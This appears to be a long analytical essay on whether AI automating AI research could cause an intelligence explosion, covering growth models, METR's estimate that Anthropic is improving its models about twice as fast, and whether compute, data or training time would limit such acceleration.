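Ord argues that the equation treats two kinds of growth as one. Growth is *super-exponential* if its percentage rate keeps rising. It is *singular* if it also approaches infinity at a particular date. Suppose that AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on. This growth would be super-exponential, and AI's capability would be enormous after a few years, but it would still be finite on any given date. So rising growth rates do not show that a singularity is coming.

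The standard equation obscures this difference because it treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea immediately made the researchers better. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because a developer has to design, build and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to the howl that builds up when a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone each time, so it rises in steps, even though it seems to rise smoothly.

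The length of a round, or generation time, limits how explosive growth can be. If a round takes three months, only four fit in a year. Each could multiply software quality by a thousand or a million, but the total gain over the year would still be finite. It would also be finite if rounds got shorter but never fell below some minimum length, even one second.

Singular growth is possible only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the AI then thinks twice as fast and finishes the next in one year, the one after that in six months, then three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if the rounds lasted one year, then a half, a third, a quarter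 and so on, their total would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity.

Ord proves that, in a model with rounds, singular growth requires only that the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and that the improvements add up to more than any finite amount. Adding the same small amount in every round is enough if the rounds shrink fast enough. If they do not, the improvements in each round will never produce a singularity, however large they are.

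A falling doubling time is therefore not enough. In the 17-month example, the last doubling takes about two weeks, but large training runs can now take three months or more. To keep up that pace, a developer would have to make each new model about 64 times better than the one before, or improve a model without training a new one from scratch.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come close to zero. An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around it in seconds, but these are a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains from rewriting them would soon run out. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop and use. A successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips could take decades.

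A minimum time for each round of improvement would also limit the gap between competitors. Suppose every round doubles software quality and rounds eventually settle at one month. A six-month lead is then six rounds, so the gap levels off at 64 times. If rounds can't get shorter than three months, the same lead is two rounds, and the gap levels off at 4 times. But if each round brings a bigger percentage improvement than the last, the gap can keep widening even after rounds stop getting shorter.

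Ord considers it quite plausible that each round would improve AI by about the same percentage. In that case, progress would be steady while people did the research and would speed up as AI took over. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, progress would settle at a much faster steady rate, then finally level off. If competitors stayed a fixed time apart, the gap in capability between them would widen during the speed-up, then hold steady, and close only when the leader levelled off.

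It would be hard to tell early on which kind of growth was under way. Ord points out that a singularity depends on how returns and generation times behave throughout the growth, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm one nor rule it out. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times.

### How much progress could fit into a year?

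Davidson and Houlden used a simulation to estimate how far and how fast software might improve after full automation. In their scenario, an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's stock of chips stays the same, and nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe or legal. They ran the simulation many times, each time drawing four inputs at random from the ranges below.

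| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster software improves when AI takes over | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Number of times the pace doubles if the amount of research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room left for software to improve, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In about 60% of runs of Davidson and Houlden's model, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. For progress within four months, those figures fell to about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means the combined effect of a year of software improvements and compute growth at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has provided half of this progress, so software alone has to advance by six years to produce three years of AI progress.

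If three years of progress at the recent pace happened evenly over one year, a six-month lead would equal a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. The same lead would equal five years of progress if ten years' worth happened evenly over one year.

All four inputs rely partly on judgement. For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden drew on a survey of only five AI researchers. When asked directly, the researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall AI progress about 5 times as fast, but their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up came to about 14 times. Both figures imply a bigger boost to software alone than Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 8. They chose a lower number because earlier AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

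To reach the middle value for r, they started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it, because better training methods make AI more capable as well as cheaper. They raised the result to 4 to include improvements made after the main stage of training. Then they reduced it to 1.7 because the stock of chips would be fixed, and to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits by 2030. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, and any of these adjustments could be wrong by more than the 0.2 between the final estimate and that threshold.

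Davidson and Houlden found that allowing for the time it takes to train new models barely changed their results. When they had AI take over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to about 30%. They think this was because they also chose more generous starting values for that version.

### Guessing where software would stop improving

The least certain input is how much software can still improve. An earlier paper, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), estimated that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (a factor of ten trillion), with a range of 9 to 17.

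They estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime. They assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29, a hundred thousand times as many. If GPT-6 could do what a person can, software could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient before it learned as efficiently as people do. They added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people do not learn as efficiently as possible either.

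Davidson and Houlden later broke this second part down. A brain gets far less data than an artificial network of similar size would ideally have, so more data might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Higher-quality data might add a factor of 3 to 300, and a better learning algorithm a factor of 3 to 30. They also counted smaller gains, such as those from AIs being able to share their thoughts directly instead of putting them into words.

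These ranges have little justification. Davidson and Houlden give no reason why a better learning algorithm could not improve efficiency by 300 or 3,000 times. Multiplying all their highest guesses gave them 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some gains might overlap. Adding the distance from AI to human learning brought the total to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. Past progress offers little guidance, because the largest such gain they cite for AI is only about two orders of magnitude, over three years.

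Davidson and Houlden treat each tenfold increase in effective compute as a year of AI progress, since that is roughly how fast it has been growing. The guesses about limits therefore largely determine the most dramatic results. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI will not make 30 years of progress in one year without a completely new approach to AI, but their simulation could not have shown 30 years of progress, because no run had room for more than 16. The chance of ten years of progress in one would also change a lot if the limits were higher or lower. The chance of three years in one is less sensitive to the limits, because every run had room for at least six. Davidson and Houlden themselves say that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

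### What the gap leaves out

All these calculations reduce AI to a single number, A, which can rise in very different ways. If A measures only efficiency, a leader with 50 times the follower's A can run 50 times as many AI workers on the same chips, but they are no smarter than the follower's. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion". It might achieve little if the workers weren't very capable. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write coherently, would probably have little effect on the world.

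A can also understate the leader's advantage. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If better software makes AI smarter, the leader might solve problems the follower could not solve with any number of chips.

Even for a single ability, the size of a gap and whether it is growing can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is based on the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by the odds themselves.

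Ord has a similar concern about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. An AI that never made a mistake on METR's kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be less creative than a person or unable to keep learning from experience.

Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord warns that AI may stop improving at other kinds of work even with unlimited effective compute. A leader could therefore be far ahead in mathematics and programming but have little or no advantage in negotiating with a rival government.

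## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI does not yet do all of any company's research, as it does in the growth model, but it now does enough for people to try to measure its effect. The most thorough estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, mostly because of AI. The true figure could be a good deal lower or higher, and most of the evidence behind the estimate is secret.

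### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

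METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company's progress in the last year would therefore have taken about two years at its earlier pace.

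The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the scores. Other ways gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR settled on "around twice" the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

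The result depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no change in the rate before or after. Adding the unreleased models makes that hard to believe. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. Unlike a one-time jump, a faster rate keeps adding to a company's advantage.

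### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. METR thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute.

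Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence is ambiguous, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret it.

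*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, with the introduction of reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents (AI that writes and runs code by itself) with OpenAI's speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic may simply have got the same boost from reasoning models a year or so later.

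This fits the public record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR could reply that it has seen internal data that nostalgebraist has not. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, but that does not settle the question, because OpenAI's lasted too.

### Anthropic's own threshold

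The size of the speed-up also matters because Anthropic has promised to watch for it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

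In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but saw none of the redacted evidence, believes that Anthropic has now crossed it. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently" cross it.

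### Eight times the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Coding is also only part of research. Suppose a project needs ten days of coding and ten days of choosing experiments and waiting for their results. If AI does the coding in an eighth of the time, the project still takes more than 11 days, so it goes less than twice as fast. Some of the extra code is also for jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years.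 The fixes are useful, but they did not save the company four years of work, because it would never have spent that long on them.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still thinks the increase in code is informative. He argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree.

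The share of work that AI does doesn't measure speed either. In August, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If it had done that work instantly and people had done everything else at their old pace, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain is probably larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%.

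### Asking the researchers

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings, thinking and writing. The article calls a gain that large very unlikely.

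People find it hard to judge how much they would have done without a tool they use all day. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked people separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in value were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because, for example, someone who can make a chart in a minute may make ten when one was enough. METR also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

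Experiments would be better evidence, but AI's popularity has made them hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. It started a larger trial that August, but many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR explained in February 2026 that losing these people probably made AI look less helpful than it was. In a later forecast for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo weighed METR's results against Anthropic's poll and guessed that AI was making coding about twice as fast, with a speedup of roughly 4% as the lower limit.

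METR has since tried to avoid this problem by giving everyone AI. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The study compares two models on one task and doesn't show how much either speeds people up compared with having no AI.

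### What AI can do by itself

Researchers can also test what AI does without human help. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the test leaves out part of research, because someone had already chosen the program and decided how to measure success. If the 52-fold gain translated directly into research, Anthropic would be moving far more than twice as fast.

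Choosing what to do is harder to test. Anthropic looked at 129 occasions when its researchers had followed an unproductive line of investigation. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time. This suggests that AI's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that AI has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments when they had chosen badly.

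Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They are also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

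Models with a 27-hour time horizon still fail half of the tasks of that length, and real research rarely comes with exact criteria for success, so a long time horizon does not mean that AI can replace a researcher for that long. Even in ordinary programming, about half of the AI-written fixes that passed one popular coding benchmark were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept, according to METR's *Notes*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them had the highest scores on its index.

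AI still seems unable to do research without people. METR tested Mythos 5.2 in September 2026 and judged it much better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but probably not able to fully automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reached the same conclusion from early results on a test called InnovationEval.

### Has the world started discovering things faster?

If AI is speeding up research, people should be making discoveries more often. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for this in public records on mathematics, security flaws in software, and optimisation, which here means making algorithms faster or more efficient.

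The increase was sharpest in software security. OpenSSL, a program that much of the internet uses for encryption, had 6 newly disclosed flaws in 2025 and 39 in about the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Attackers exploited few of the extra flaws, though. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 45% more flaws than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited flaws.

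METR thought mathematics had probably accelerated but found the speedup hard to measure. The evidence is much stronger now. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record for a full year was four.

Optimisation is the closest of these fields to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration across the seven long-running efforts it looked at. In one, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, and five improvements attributed to AI provided a fairly small part of that. The chess program Stockfish was gaining about 50 Elo points a year, with no sign of acceleration.

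One of the seven has since changed dramatically. Mathematicians had spent decades looking for faster ways to multiply very large tables of numbers. The number of steps rises as a power of the table's size, and six improvements since 2010 had lowered the exponent by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25 and proved that it can go no lower. This theoretical result may never make a real program faster, but it shows how quickly AI can change a field that METR had found to be moving at its usual pace.

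METR also pointed out that companies may be making discoveries about AI that they keep secret. Public records could then show little acceleration even if research inside the companies was speeding up a great deal.

### A one-off gain or a chain reaction?

Doubling the speed of research could lead to an intelligence explosion only if the extra progress improves AI enough to make the next advance come sooner still. Otherwise, it is a one-off gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), which Whitfill and Cunningham introduce in METR's *Notes*, models whether this feedback could be strong enough to cause an explosion.

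In the growth model, progress under full automation accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The threshold is higher while people still do part of the work. With full automation, doubling software quality doubles research effort. Suppose that today it raises effort by only about 40%, because people can't keep up with the AI. Doubling research effort then takes two doublings of software quality, so r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate by feedback alone. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r were all below 2. But the 40% is only an example, and nobody has published a measurement of the real figure.

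Anthropic's scores do not yet show a self-sustaining acceleration, in which the rate of progress would keep rising, perhaps to two, then three, then five times the old rate. By nostalgebraist's reading, the rate has been roughly steady since it rose in late 2025, as one would expect from a one-off gain. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest internal models. This could be the start of a further rise, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

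Cotra thinks AI must help more and more even to sustain twice the old pace of progress. She first estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Overall progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so if software alone is to double it, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software progress in turn depends on both experiments and researchers' work. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so with the same chips for experiments, researchers must work four times as fast to double the pace of software progress and nine times as fast to triple it.

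New ideas also get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now makes researchers about ten times as fast, and that this figure must keep rising to sustain the new rate of progress. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times. If Cotra is right, the feedback is already strong, because AI has improved fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. If progress continues to speed up, she says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

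Her tenfold figure rests on a simple model and on METR's contested estimate. If the true acceleration due to AI were 1.3, the same method would give a much smaller number. A few months earlier, Redwood Research found even a fourfold gain hard to believe, though the models have improved since. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

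### Who is speeding up?

Doubling the pace of research can lengthen or shorten a lead, depending on whose pace doubles and when. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's pace doubles. The table shows where the two would be a year later if nothing else changed.

| Who speeds up | Capability gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Lead |
|---|---|---|
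| Only the leader | 18 | 18 months |
| Both on the same day | 6 | 3 months |
| The follower, six months after the leader | 12 | 6 months |

If both companies speed up at the same time, perhaps because they start using the same new tool, the capability gap stays the same, but the follower can reach the leader's current level in half the time. If only the leader speeds up, its lead triples in a year, even without further acceleration.

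The public evidence does not show which case is closest to the truth. METR has studied only one company in this depth. Its estimate from all developers' models is lower, at 1.4, but this does not prove that the other companies are moving more slowly, because METR's explanations for the lower figure concern how well benchmarks measure Anthropic's models. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI was first in the most recent speed-up and led for a while, until Anthropic sped up about a year later and caught up. That matches the last row of the table, except that the follower eventually did better than the leader.

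When a company sells its best models, its rivals can use them for their own AI research. Anthropic tried to limit this when it released Fable 5 by adding restrictions that make the model less effective at helping others build leading language models, including at designing the systems that train them. Anthropic's own researchers can also use models it has not released.

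## Would computing power, data or training time hold back self-improving AI?

A company that automated its research could run millions of AI researchers, but it could not test all their ideas at once, because testing an idea usually means training a model, which takes chips, data and time. If these stay scarce, research will speed up much less than the number of researchers grows, and the leading company will gain a smaller lead than it otherwise would.

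### Why more researchers may need more chips

Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new method will improve AI. They have to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. A method can look sensible and do nothing, or help a small model and fail in a large one.

Developers use most of their research compute for experiments and other training that does not directly produce a released model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the final training of OpenAI's models took 10% of its research and development compute in 2024. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Developers evidently think experiments are worth the money, but this doesn't show how well they could manage with fewer if they had much better researchers.

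Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much a given mix of inputs produces. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking that people or AIs do, and F is the resulting research effort. γ (gamma) is the weight given to compute. σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more thinking can replace scarce compute. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits the research effort.

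Suppose that compute and research labour both start at 1 and have equal weight, so research effort also starts at 1. Labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. It will never reach 2, however much labour the company adds. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)^2, or about 30, and more labour would keep raising it without limit.

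The table gives the results for other values. When σ is only a little below 1, there is still a ceiling, but it is high and research takes a long time to approach it.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 8 | 110 | About 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
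| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

Progress slows once research effort nears its ceiling, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. With σ below 1, this model therefore allows an intelligence explosion only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. But then a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible. With σ above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that r (the returns to research effort) is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2.

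### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI developers responded to changing prices. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have bought so much more of it that pay became a smaller share of their research spending. If researchers and compute are of little use without each other, pay should have become a larger share. Pay's share fell, and they estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

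They then repeated the calculation, counting large experiments instead of raw compute, because an experiment may be useful only if it is close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not manage with fewer experiments. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin of error includes zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

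The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Even if researchers could learn what they need from tests a thousandth the size of those runs, the tests would have to grow tenfold whenever the runs did. To avoid a bottleneck, the fraction would have to keep shrinking. Better algorithms don't solve the problem, because they make experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion. A company can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

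Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had just one figure for research compute: according to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although the second calculation is meant to measure that number's effect. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to work other than final training suggests a very different ratio, though the two figures may define research differently.

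Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. The data for the first are better. But allowing for the size of training runs reversed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were what mattered.

### Is the bottleneck weaker than it looks?

Davidson had already replied to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make software improve only about six times as fast as today. Other estimates from the wider economy put the maximum at between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

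Davidson finds any limit below 10 times implausible. With unlimited help from superhuman researchers, a company could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and make all its software more efficient. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. But his figure is a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could argue that the maximum speed is low.

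Economic estimates also come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas automation might raise it by a factor of thousands or millions. And they measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the typical one. Their median guess was six times, which would be a large gain with no extra chips, but none of them had seen such a situation.

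Davidson's most direct reply is that research needs experiments, not chips as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of researchers. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second calculation. But according to Davidson, the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not.

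This is good evidence against an elasticity close to zero, because with an elasticity that low, extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. But this holds only if people have measured progress in algorithms correctly, and some of the progress they credit to algorithms may have come from the growth in compute.

Davidson concluded that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He put the chance of a very large software explosion, in which software alone raises effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, at 10% to 40%. Across his range for σ, the table above gives similar results for a hundredfold increase in labour (6 to 10 times the research effort) but very different ones for a millionfold increase (24 to 1,000 times). If he is right, a shortage of compute would matter mainly in the later stages.

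A leader might not need those later stages. If its software improved six times as fast as before, a six-month lead would equal three years of software progress at the old pace, even without further acceleration.

### Progress that only works with more chips

Researchers can't observe the quality of algorithms directly, so they usually take the total improvement in AI, subtract what they would expect from the extra compute, and credit the rest to better algorithms. This works only if a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. But Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs and relatively small gains in small ones. Developers would therefore have gained less from inventing the transformer if they had not kept buying chips.

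Cunningham and colleagues report 2025 estimates of this effect by Gundlach and others. For the main stage of training, algorithms have become about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, but 2.5 times as efficient at the largest scale.

Suppose algorithm quality and training compute are both rated 10. The usual method multiplies them to get a capability of 100. If AI researchers made the algorithms 100 times better with no new chips, capability would rise to 10,000. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which algorithms count only up to the level of compute available. However good the algorithms became, capability would then stay at 100 until the developer got more chips.

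Estimates of r come from years when compute was growing quickly, so this effect would make them too high. At 1.5 times a year, the growth rate is less than half what it is at 2.5 times. Cutting r by the same proportion would reduce the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.9 to about 0.84, which is too low for an explosion. That cut is probably too large, because a developer that stopped buying chips would still be training at today's large scale.

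Developers may also have found methods that suit large training runs because those were the runs they were planning. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement might still be possible, though researchers would have to shift their search to such methods.

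### Who gains when chips are scarce?

If research labour cannot replace compute, a lead in software matters less and a lead in chips matters more. Suppose a leader has 100 units of research labour and 1 unit of compute for experiments, while a follower has 25 units of labour and 2 of compute. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.5, the leader's research effort is about 2 and the follower's is about 3.7, so the follower progresses almost twice as fast. If σ is 2, the leader's effort is about 30 and the follower's is about 10.

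A leader with the most chips as well as the best AI could lengthen its lead in either case. Rivals with fewer chips might copy its methods but gain little from those that work best in very large training runs. But a leader with fewer chips than its rivals could lose its lead even if its AI researchers were better.

AI systems that do research need chips, so a company has to divide its supply between running them and running their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding inside the company had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company with more chips can do more of both. Success may also bring in money to buy chips, though Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money AI developers spend still comes from investors rather than customers. Companies that are behind can therefore buy chips before they have a winning product.

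### How to settle the compute question

An AI company could test this directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. The company could use AI agents for the labour, which would make the test cheaper and let it vary the labour a hundredfold or more, instead of extrapolating from a small difference.

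To answer Whitfill and Wu's question, the company would need to repeat the test with models of several sizes. If the methods that work best in small models still work best as models grow, useful experiments can stay small and the bottleneck is weak. If the best methods keep changing with size, experiments have to grow with the training runs, and extra researchers will soon run short of compute.

Developers may already have much of the evidence in their records. They could publish how large their experiments have been each year, and how often small ones correctly predicted what would work in the final training run. An easier but less reliable method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report how they divide research spending among people,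 experiments and running AI researchers. Almost no public information exists on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

### Waiting for training to finish

A company with plenty of chips still has to wait for its models to train, which can take three months or more for the largest. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to shorten the wait. A developer can keep improving a finished model through further training or better tools, or it can use more efficient methods to train a new model of a given ability in less time. They say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

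The second approach involves a trade-off between training speed and model quality. If training became eight times as efficient, a developer could repeat a 90-day run in about 11 days, but the new model would be no better than the last. To get a better model, the developer would have to use some of the gain for more training, so the run would take longer than 11 days.

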